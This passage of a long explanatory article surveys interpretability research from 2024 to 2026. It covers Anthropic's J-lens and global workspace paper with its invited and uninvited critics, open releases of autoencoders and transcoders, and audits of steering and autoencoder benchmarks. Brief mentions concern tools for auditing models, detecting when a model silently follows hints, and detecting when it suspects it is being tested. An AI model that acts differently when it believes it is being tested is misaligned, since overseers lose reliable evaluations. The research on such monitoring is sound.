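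| Does holding a concept in mind interfere with another task? | Performance falls moderately when the model has to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic |
| Does the model need the J-space to suppress an automatic response? | Removing a concept from the early part of the workspace barely affects naming it, but makes failures to avoid it about five times as common |
| Does it need the J-space to connect two things across a gap? | In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space hurts predictions across longer gaps but not between adjacent words |

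In the fourth test, Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. People find a similar task hard when they perceive something without being aware of it, because they can't deliberately avoid giving it as their answer. The fifth test adapts an experiment on conditioning. Lindsey suggested sequences in which, for example, "river" always comes last if "violin" comes first, with a varying number of words between them.

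This is stronger evidence of influence than almost anything in the earlier episodes. The reviewers' questions came first, the analyses match them closely, and Anthropic published their account of the order of events. The team might have run one or two of these tests anyway, but Lindsey designed the fifth in response to the reviewers' proposal.

Dehaene and Naccache wanted to show a model images at increasing contrast and see whether the J-space switched on at a threshold. In the first analysis, Anthropic used ambiguous evidence instead, so it addressed a slightly different question. The two reviewers still write that this kind of sudden entry "remains to be fully demonstrated".

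All five additions also made Claude appear to match the reviewers' own theory more closely. That may simply be how the experiments turned out, but readers can't tell whether the team tried other analyses at this stage and left them out.

### Where the other reviewers held back

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the moral status of AI, accepted less of the argument. They thought Anthropic had good evidence that Claude can both reason with and report some of the information inside it. They weren't convinced that this information forms a single system, because different parts of the J-space might influence the model through separate mechanisms and have little effect on one another.

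They pointed out that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so it would not be surprising if those directions also had unusually wide effects elsewhere. They also noted that Anthropic's evidence for mechanisms that carry the whole J-space around the model consisted of averages, which could result from the mechanisms carrying only a few parts of it well.

The third reviewer was Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic's. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) divides the paper into four claims. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which he had already suspected, and that the J-lens reads this memory better than the logit lens. He is "somewhat persuaded" that the J-lens is useful in practice, more for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour than for confirming them.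 He gives no firm opinion on the fourth claim, that the working memory resembles a global workspace, and finds it the least interesting.

Nanda also looked for simpler explanations. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, Claude apparently works out France and then Paris. It could instead combine a general sense of Frenchness with the need for a capital, without first working out France. In that case, replacing Paris in its activations should work about as well as replacing France. In follow-up experiments, Anthropic's researchers found that replacing France worked considerably better in Claude's middle layers, so the simpler explanation is probably wrong there.

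It did not fail so clearly on another model. Working from an advance draft of the paper, Nanda and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. When they tried questions like the one about champagne, replacing the answer always worked better than replacing the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy.

The other results varied. The J-lens found the correct spelling of mistyped words, and it found English words while the model was reading other languages. Replacing concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thought this might be because of mistakes in the setup or Qwen's weaker abilities.

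Nanda nevertheless concluded that he had replicated the paper's core claims, which seems a little generous. In his review of the Claude results, he called the arithmetic experiment particularly compelling and said he could see no good alternative explanation for examples such as the poetry, but those were the two experiments that failed on Qwen. The replication supports the J-lens as a way of reading concepts more than it supports the account of step-by-step reasoning.

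It also reported a new finding about Qwen, which has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does this mean". The J-lens showed these phrases when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences. When given the sentence "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun. When the researchers steered it away from the phrases, it instead wrote about the nutritional benefits of eggs.

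Nanda had reservations about one of Anthropic's practical tests, in which an auditing agent with the J-lens tried to explain odd behaviour. Anthropic had taken some of the answers it treated as correct from natural language autoencoders, which Nanda didn't trust enough to be sure those answers were right. Viswanath, an outside researcher, responded with an experiment that splits a concept's direction into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. When Viswanath injected the outside part, the model denied noticing anything, but a natural language autoencoder named the concept nearly every time. This shows that an autoencoder can detect an injected concept, but not how often it names a concept that isn't there.

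### Erik Hoel's objections

The harshest criticism came from Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher whom Anthropic had not invited to review the paper. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Hoel (2026) objects that the J-lens measures what a model is inclined to report. Scientists also use reports as their main evidence that a person is conscious of something. If a theory identifies consciousness with reportable information, a test that measures reportable information can never refute it. Hoel had warned of this problem in workspace theories before Anthropic's paper appeared.

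Hoel has a point that reportability counts for little as a discovery when the method selects for it. But the other results could have come out differently. For example, the definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that replacing a word will change Claude's answers about Spanish and leave its written Spanish alone. Hoel replies that reasoning and flexible use naturally accompany reportability, but admits to not having dealt with every experiment. That reply explains the general pattern better than the lack of effect on tasks that need no deliberate reasoning.

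Hoel also disputes where the workspace ends. In the model's last layers, the J-space mostly contains the next word the model will say. Gurnee and colleagues call these "motor" layers and exclude them from the workspace. Hoel argues that if the theory is about what a model can report, the layers closest to the report should count most. The researchers concede that their judgement was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor layers.

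Anthropic supports the boundary with a chart that compares how the J-lens directions are arranged at every pair of layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three clear blocks. Hoel reproduces someone else's analysis of open models that can also reason in several steps, and in those models the blocks mostly disappear. Nanda's replication similarly found four or five less distinct bands in Qwen. Anthropic's paper mentions that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that leaving out some layers made the chart look sharper.

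Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Hoel. The invited reviewers had already raised milder versions of two of these objections. Butlin and colleagues noted the effect of selecting influential directions, and Nanda reported the untidy bands. None of the reviewers argued that workspace theory is unfalsifiable, an objection the theory's founders were unlikely to make.

Follow-up work from Nanda's group suggests that some of the untidiness comes from the J-lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues found little readable content in roughly the first third of Claude's layers and treated those layers as the stage before the workspace. But errors in the J-lens can build up as the calculation runs backwards from the final layer. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating certain parts of the calculation as constants. On the name "Michael Jordan", it found "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens needed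 20 layers. On Qwen, it also showed two or three bands instead of four or five, which is closer to what Anthropic's paper described.

So at least some early layers hold readable concepts that the J-lens misses, and an empty J-lens readout is poor evidence that the workspace has not yet begun. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models. Camila Blank's *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for eight models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes another improvement, building the average from only the token pairs with the strongest effects.

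Researchers have also begun to build a common test for such tools. WorkspaceBench has 3,356 questions in 27 groups about intermediate results that a model should be computing, so it can test whether a readout is correct, which a reconstruction score can't do.

### What the reviewers were in no position to check

Casper complained in 2024 that Anthropic avoided peer review, which he thought would catch overstated claims. Inviting reviewers partly addresses that complaint, though Anthropic's only stated reason is that it wanted independent perspectives. The arrangement is better than most journal review in one respect, because readers can see who the reviewers were and what they doubted. Early access to the draft also let Nanda's group finish a replication in time for his review.

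However, the reviewers could not run experiments on Claude themselves, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. Dehaene and Naccache had to ask for analyses and accept the results. Nanda's group could work independently only on a different model, Qwen, so when the arithmetic experiment failed there, no one could say whether the cause was the model, the setup or the original claim.

The choice of reviewers probably affected which questions were asked more than how honestly they were answered. Dehaene and Naccache asked how closely Claude resembles a theory they had helped create. Butlin and colleagues had called for research of this kind in 2023, and Nanda already believed in something like the working memory. A reviewer who rejected the theory would have asked for different controls, and perhaps for the comparison across open models to be done before publication. No editor could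 require changes or reject the paper.

The published comments also did not cover the publicity, which was much of what bothered Hoel. Gurnee and colleagues write that a model with its J-space suppressed "struggles" with more complex internal reasoning, but Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

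## 2024 to 2026: the labs release more dictionaries and tools

Researchers who can't experiment on Claude can still experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Between 2024 and 2026 the three labs released code and many dictionaries for open models, but did not release the equivalents for their main commercial models.

| Date | What the lab released | Open models covered | What stayed private |
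|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI: code and sparse autoencoders | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 and its autoencoder |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: circuit-tracing library | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at first | Claude and its transcoders |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, in five sizes | Gemini |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: natural language autoencoders and training code | Several, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B | Claude and the versions made for it |
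| July 2026 | Anthropic: code for the Jacobian lens | Most open language models | Claude and its lenses |

### OpenAI shares its work on GPT-2

OpenAI released dictionaries with its paper on GPT-4, but they were for GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019. For GPT-4 itself, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) links only to a website of example texts that activate the latents. Visitors can judge whether those texts have something in common, but they would need the model itself to find out whether a latent misses other relevant texts or how amplifying the latent changes GPT-4's behavior.

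OpenAI's most damaging admission was that GPT-4, with the autoencoder inserted, performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That figure, which outsiders cannot verify, is at the mild end of Bushnaq's estimate for such autoencoders.

OpenAI said it hoped to make it easier for other researchers to train autoencoders at scale. It was probably not reacting to Casper's May 2024 criticism, since Neuronpedia lists an earlier OpenAI autoencoder for GPT-2 small from December 2023.

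### Anthropic asks for help with circuits

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library two months after its papers on the method. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the code. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a web version. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs for Gemma use transcoders that DeepMind had trained for the first Gemma Scope.

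A user can draw a graph for a prompt, guess how the model reached its answer, and test the guess by changing latents. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggests the model works out Texas, combines it with the idea of a capital, and gets Austin. When the user suppresses the latents for Texas, the model answers Albany, the capital of New York. When the user suppresses those for "capital" instead, it answers Texas. Adding a latent for California produces Sacramento. Lin calls this kind of result strong evidence but not proof.

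Anthropic openly sought outside contributions in return. It published graphs that its researchers hadn't analysed and invited the community to find interesting circuits in them. Lin, who leads Neuronpedia, wrote that the purpose of introducing others to a promising line of research is to let them contribute to it. According to Lin, Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method.

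By August 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode and two other organisations had written a joint report on circuit research. Four teams together trained and compared eleven types of transcoder. Only five months earlier, DeepMind's interpretability team had doubted that transcoders would transform the field.

### Why DeepMind trained another set

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, nine months after its team cut back research on sparse autoencoders and in the same month that the team gave up on full reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

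The set covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, before and after their training as chatbots. Each layer has both autoencoders and transcoders. Other dictionaries, including cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes, span several layers.

The team justifies the release mainly by pointing to other people's research. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) cite "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study models and their circuits. They were encouraged by the quality of the research that the first release enabled, and they credit Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders with showing why it helps to follow latents across layers. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* addresses the apparent contradiction in one sentence. The team had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, but still hoped this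 release would be useful to the community.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because in March the team had stopped trying to improve autoencoders but kept them as a tool. A full set costs far more to train than a probe or a steering vector, so it makes sense for one rich lab to train it once. The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, which suggests that much of the work was finished within six months of the cutback, though some of it may have begun earlier.

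The outsiders whose work McDougall and colleagues give as a reason were mostly users of autoencoders, not critics. Criticism had more effect on how the team trained the new set:

- The team used Matryoshka training, which reduces feature absorption, the fault that Nanda credits Bloom and Chanin with discovering.
- It added a penalty on latents that are active too often, adapted from the unfinished research in its March post.
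- It trained the chat versions on conversations in which Gemma had written the replies. The team's test on harmful requests had suggested that the old autoencoders lacked concepts specific to chat.

Only the first of these changes can be traced to outsiders. Google DeepMind writes that Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope", but doesn't say who discovered them. In their own announcement, the researchers say only that the training helps.

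The team also changed the main sparsity penalty. In the first Gemma Scope, each active latent added the same amount, so the researchers had to adjust λ to get the sparsity they wanted. The new penalty depends on the distance from a target number of active latents, $L^*$:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \cdot \frac{2}{L^*}(L - L^*)^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents actually active. With a target of 50, a token that activates exactly 50 latents incurs no penalty, one that activates 40 or 60 incurs a penalty of 4λ, and one that activates 100 incurs a penalty of 100λ. Training therefore pushes the number of active latents towards the target, whether it is too high or too low. This is useful in a public release because people can choose a sparsity and get roughly that sparsity at any layer.

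These releases let outsiders use better dictionaries to repeat the comparison with simpler methods, but they don't resolve the complaint that those methods often do better on practical tasks.

### Reputation and recruiting

The company's announcement differs noticeably in tone from the researchers', and the company clearly wanted some credit for its contribution to safety. Google DeepMind says that, as far as it knows, Gemma Scope 2 is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab, and compares it to a microscope. It doesn't mention the cutback. To show why large models matter, it cites a 27-billion-parameter model that helped find a possible route to a cancer therapy, but concedes that the new dictionaries were not trained on that model.

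Recruiting is another plausible motive, though the evidence is indirect. Shah and Farquhar list Gemma Scope 2 among their group's achievements in a post that also invites job applications. The course materials of ARENA, which trains people to work on AI safety, were due to switch from the first Gemma Scope to the second, so newcomers would learn the field on DeepMind's tools. Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracing library as a fellow at Anthropic and later listed the company as his affiliation. However, a lab could get these benefits from many kinds of publication without storing 110 petabytes of data.

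The first Gemma Scope is the best evidence that DeepMind was not releasing these tools only to look good. Outsiders used it to produce the negative results that DeepMind later cited, which would have given a company concerned only with its image a reason to stop. The team still released a larger set for outsiders to use.

No lab named a critic as its reason for any of these releases. The releases do address one of the complaints from 2024, that outsiders could run many of the missing tests but couldn't afford the training. The labs may have agreed with that complaint or wanted more people working on their methods.

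### Anthropic's tools from 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic released training code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained autoencoders for several open models. The MATS group used this code in its test with false statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) explains how to use two of the trained autoencoders through Neuronpedia, which limits each person to 120 requests an hour. Lin and Chanin also ask readers to train autoencoders for other models, improve the training method and, most usefully, design accuracy tests that are hard to game.

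The July release of the Jacobian lens included code for the core methods and a demonstration on open models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* reports ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

In this case, the detail in the paper may have mattered more than the code. Nanda writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that a coding agent given the paper rebuilt the lens fairly well. In Anthropic's tests, averaging over 10 texts worked almost as well as averaging over 1,000. Nanda's group used only four texts to make a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took about an hour on eight high-end chips. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, although the group didn't test it thoroughly.

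Anthropic doesn't support all its tools equally. On the page for *headvis*, a program for examining attention heads, Anthropic warns that nobody maintains the code and that it isn't accepting contributions. Refusing contributions hardly fits a plan to get free labour, though outsiders must fix whatever breaks.

### Transcoder latents that turn out to be neurons

Open dictionaries let researchers compare many models at once. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the transcoders' latents closely match single neurons. Both researchers are outside DeepMind but are affiliated with Anthropic, another major lab.

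Each neuron of this kind responds to one direction in the activation and, when active, adds another direction to it. A transcoder's latents do the same, so the researchers could compare the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if both of its directions had a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. These thresholds allow angles of up to about 45 to 53 degrees, but a chance match is unlikely because unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly always close to perpendicular. In most of the transcoders, the matching latents also formed a clearly separate cluster.

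In the later layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the latents that matched a neuron made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary but 57.9 percent of all the times a latent was active. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.1 and 82.8 percent. The latents that didn't match a neuron varied more when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried using neurons in place of latents. They replaced the layer with only its most active neurons plus a small trained correction, and this preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did. The neurons need no additional training, so this is the kind of baseline that critics had been asking for.

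Transcoders still did better on other measures. They reconstructed the layer's output more accurately and were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of the phrases tested, the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase, which almost never happened with neurons. A neuron's weaker activations also remained hard to interpret. Transcoders therefore still have some use, but the result casts doubt on how much they add in later layers.

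Outsiders have also used the releases for other tests. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checks whether the public labels on Gemma Scope 2's latents hold up when the language, script or wording changes, and repeats its main analyses on three sizes of Gemma. One reader of Nanda's review tested whether a ready-made Jacobian lens could detect when a small Qwen model silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for a win.

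### Claims about Claude

Tests like these can show whether a method works on open models, but a failed test leaves the same doubt about Claude as Nanda's arithmetic experiment on Qwen. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote the second line of a rhyme. They edited the description of its activation to mention a mouse and turned the edit into a steering vector, which changed the rhyme about half the time. Neuronpedia couldn't reproduce this kind of planning in a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, using an autoencoder that an outsider had trained for it. The autoencoder may be worse, or the model may be too small to plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used open transcoders to study larger and smaller Qwen models, makes it more plausible that the model is too small.

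*JLence*, a reproduction of the Jacobian lens experiments on a Mac, ran into the same difficulty. It used code written from a description in a blog post and tested four Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. Five of the six main findings held up at least roughly. For example, replacing "France" with "China" inside the models changed their answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. But on the largest model, the same replacement also changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing.

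The sixth finding, about which abilities depend on the J-space, did not replicate on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reported that removing the J-space from Claude nearly eliminated its multi-step reasoning but left it fluent. On Gemma, removing a version of the J-space cut performance on such reasoning by 35.6 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for a random space of the same size. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" also made Gemma begin to write in French, which Claude had not done.

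*JLence* attributes the difference to the size of the models and a simpler way of finding the J-space. That may well be right, and experiments on larger open models could test it, but they wouldn't settle what happens in Claude.

Even with Claude's weights, outsiders would need Anthropic's training data and users' real conversations with Claude to check some of its claims. Anthropic confirmed its explanation of Claude's unexpected replies in Russian by finding faulty examples in the training data. It also compared safety tests with real conversations to test whether its descriptions show when a model suspects it is being tested. This second check would be indirect even with the data because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what the model believes.

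## 2026: later tests of the evidence the labs had acted on

Most of the negative results that DeepMind cited in March 2025 came from its own open dictionaries, so anyone could check these results too. In May 2026, two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark published a new steering test in which autoencoders did much better than they had in *AxBench*. Two other papers that year questioned the scores used to judge autoencoders, which matters for the critics' results as well as the labs'.

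### Labels from people

*AxBench* had relied on Neuronpedia's AI-written, often poor descriptions of latents. For *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen got their labels from people instead. They used posts from 11 question-and-answer forums on Stack Exchange, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag their own posts with labels such as "baseball".

For each post, the researchers measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active. They treated the latent as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share passes a threshold, then compared the predictions with the tags people had chosen. The score for each pair of latent and tag is a version of F1, a standard measure that penalises both missed posts and false alarms. They calculated it as if every tag applied to one post in a thousand, so that common and rare tags were comparable:

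$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + 999A}$$

Here $R$ is the share of tagged posts that the latent catches, and $A$ is its false alarm rate, the share of other posts it wrongly flags. A latent that catches half of the baseball posts with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would score 0.40, while one that catches 90 percent with a rate of 1 percent would score 0.15. The method therefore strongly favors latents with few false alarms, even if they miss many of the tagged posts.

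The researchers dropped rare tags and any latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best remaining pairs. They steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model with these latents at two layers, choosing a separate strength for each latent. An AI judge scored the answers as in *AxBench*. With the "alcohol" latent turned up, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly but added a warning about excessive drinking, and the answer scored 1.5 out of 2. With the "China" latent turned up, the model responded to a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it didn't address the question.

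On several forums, the latents' average score reached the 0.615 that *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, up from about 0.16 for latents in *AxBench*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, it might train a 4,000 by 4 table and a 4 by 4,000 table, which multiply out to a full-size correction, so it trains 32,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

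Prompting still did better overall, but steering with latents now scored nearly as high on the judge's separate rating for whether the concept appears, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and don't expect it to be very useful in products. They think it is more useful to researchers for checking that a latent's label is right.

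### How much of AxBench this overturns

The new result shows that some latents steer well and that *AxBench* made them look worse than they are. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested random latents with Neuronpedia descriptions and got scores about as low as before, so the improvement seems to come from how they chose and labelled the latents. The chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions.

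LoRA's score came from the original *AxBench* concepts, which weakens the comparison with it. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier for a model to interpret. LoRA might also have improved if the researchers had trained it on the tags.

The two studies also worked in opposite directions. *AxBench* started with a concept and required each method to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with a large set of latents and tags and kept the best matches, so a concept with no good latent dropped out. In 2024 Casper had criticised researchers for choosing edits because a suitable latent existed, and his criticism also applies to Jørgensen and Hansen's study. A developer who wants to change a particular behaviour still doesn't know whether there will be a latent for it.

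This probably explains a good part of the improvement. Wu, Arora and colleagues had already used labelled examples to find a better latent for each of their concepts, and steering did not improve. *From Input to Output* (2026) tried a more thorough method on 500 *AxBench* concepts in the smaller Gemma 2 model. An AI agent described both what activates a latent and what turning it up does, and an AI judge decided which latents looked worth steering with. Averaged over stricter and looser versions of this filter, the score was 23.2 percent higher than with no filter, which implies a rise from only 0.140 to about 0.17. The filter Jørgensen and Hansen had used to remove ineffective latents did slightly worse than no filter, which fits their finding that it made only a modest difference.

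*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also raised steering scores by selecting latents on all three models it tested, though the relative gain was smallest on the largest model. Selection helps, but there is little evidence that it would let latents match LoRA on concepts someone else has chosen.

The new method also failed to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B well with another group's autoencoders. But the judge may have been too strict. When the "cavalry" latent made the model add a hungry horse to a sentence about a chicken, the judge gave it no credit for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear bias for or against any method.

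None of this affects the results on probing or unlearning, or DeepMind's own experiment with harmful requests. If the Danish result had come out before March 2025, DeepMind's team would have had to describe the evidence on steering as mixed, but most of its case would have been the same.

### Autoencoders with random parts

The other two papers concern how to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one. Besides running their synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma and Llama models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values, which kept the autoencoders from learning properly. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model instead.

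In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed, so the autoencoder could learn only when to use each one. In another, the encoder's weights were random, which largely fixed what each latent responded to. In a third, each decoder direction could turn by at most about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. If the usual scores indicate that training has found real concepts, all three versions should score much lower than an ordinary autoencoder.

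These are the results for one popular design on a middle layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classifying text with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Arrows kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Arrows fixed in random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

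On classification, where guessing would score 0.5, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 and the one with fixed random directions scored 0.69. With more than 73,000 latents, some will match a concept by luck. An AI model could also explain latents whose directions were near-random almost as well as ordinary ones, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90. The editing test tries to change the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language it gives for the city.

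The paper's summary overstates the result when it says that the random versions "match" ordinary autoencoders. The paper compares the ordinary autoencoder with whichever random version scored best on each measure, and no single version matched it on all of them. Across several layers and models, the ordinary autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on classification and editing.

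The version with near-random arrows is also less random than it sounds. A random arrow's cosine similarity to any particular concept is near 0, but turning it 37 degrees towards the concept raises this to 0.6, so training could still bring these arrows much closer to concepts. However, when the researchers limited the turn to about 18 degrees, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the score evidently doesn't depend much on where the arrows point.

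Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of autoencoders. An easier version of their synthetic experiment, in which all 3,200 concepts were equally common, supports that reading. One autoencoder design found 99.9 percent of the concepts, while another found only three but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

### When the benchmark is unreliable

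Chanin, who had helped write *SAEBench*, audited six of its scores. In the simplest check, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. One score measures whether switching off the latents for a profession damages a detector for that profession more than detectors for other professions. At one setting this score averaged 0.094, but two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 for a comparison based on single runs to be reliable.

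Chanin then trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders, each from three random starts. On several scores, a different autoencoder did best in each of the three sets of runs. For synthetic data with known concepts, Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder by giving it the correct concepts. It ranked below 11 of the 35 autoencoders trained on the data on a score that measures how well latents can remove a misleading association.

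An unreliable score can make a useless change look like progress, and some of the small leads often cited as evidence for new designs may be luck. But the same noise can hide real progress, which weakens some of the negative findings. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that two years of new designs brought no statistically significant improvement in probing. According to Chanin, it is hard to tell variants of one design apart even with the best score in the audit, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. DeepMind's researchers had wondered about this in March 2025, when several attempts to improve their autoencoders made no clear difference to their results.

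The comparisons with simpler methods hold up better. The gap between prompting and latents in *AxBench* is too large for random seeds to plausibly explain. These comparisons also don't depend on whether latents are a model's true concepts, because an engineer who wants to catch harmful requests can count each method's mistakes.

The most reliable score Chanin tested is a version of the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. It uses their 113 datasets, while the older probing score in *SAEBench* uses five. On the newer score, a difference of about 0.01 or more between two autoencoders exceeds the noise from changing the random seed. That is somewhat reassuring about the evidence DeepMind relied on, but Chanin tested whether the score ranks autoencoders consistently, not whether the comparison with linear probes was fair. The audit did not cover *AxBench* or the measure of unlearning.

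### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for finding or changing concepts named in advance, as probing, steering and unlearning require.

Their main example is a study that the two lead authors had worked on, about what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

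The argument for why discovery is easier is good. A latent that responds to only 60 of every 100 headlines that express surprise would make a poor detector, but researchers can still get the idea of studying surprise from it. They can then have people or a language model label all the headlines for surprise and test the idea on those labels. They no longer need the latent at that point, so its mistakes do little harm.

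Peng and colleagues also cite work that uses autoencoders to compare language models or to study the human ratings used to train them. One study found that raters often preferred toxic answers. Another found that the larger of two versions of a model was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts, a difference that researchers probably wouldn't have thought to test for.

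Studies that use autoencoders for discovery also need baselines. The headline study had them, but in Anthropic's auditing game a plain search of the training documents achieved much of what the autoencoder did, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe could expose a fault they had thought only an autoencoder would reveal. Repeating the headline study with the partly random autoencoders would be useful. If they produced equally good hypotheses, the benefit would come from having a long list of candidates rather than from finding the model's concepts.

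The division between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones has also become less sharp. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) lists the position paper under its original title, which recommended using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". The later title drops the quoted phrase, and the paper now mentions increasingly positive results on known concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen report another positive result, at least for concepts that have a good latent.

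### The labs stay on course

In June 2025, a position paper by Peng and colleagues gave a clearer account of a practice that DeepMind's team had already adopted. In March the team had taken much the same position, saying that autoencoders were useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for. Nanda later co-authored one of the discovery studies that the paper cites.

The two labs' later publications show no change of direction after the 2026 papers. Anthropic was still developing autoencoders in June. In July, Shah and Farquhar still summed up DeepMind's practical tests as mostly negative and named no outside papers. The Danish result gave DeepMind little reason to reconsider, since prompting still performed best and its team had moved on to problems such as detecting misuse, where linear probes were already working.
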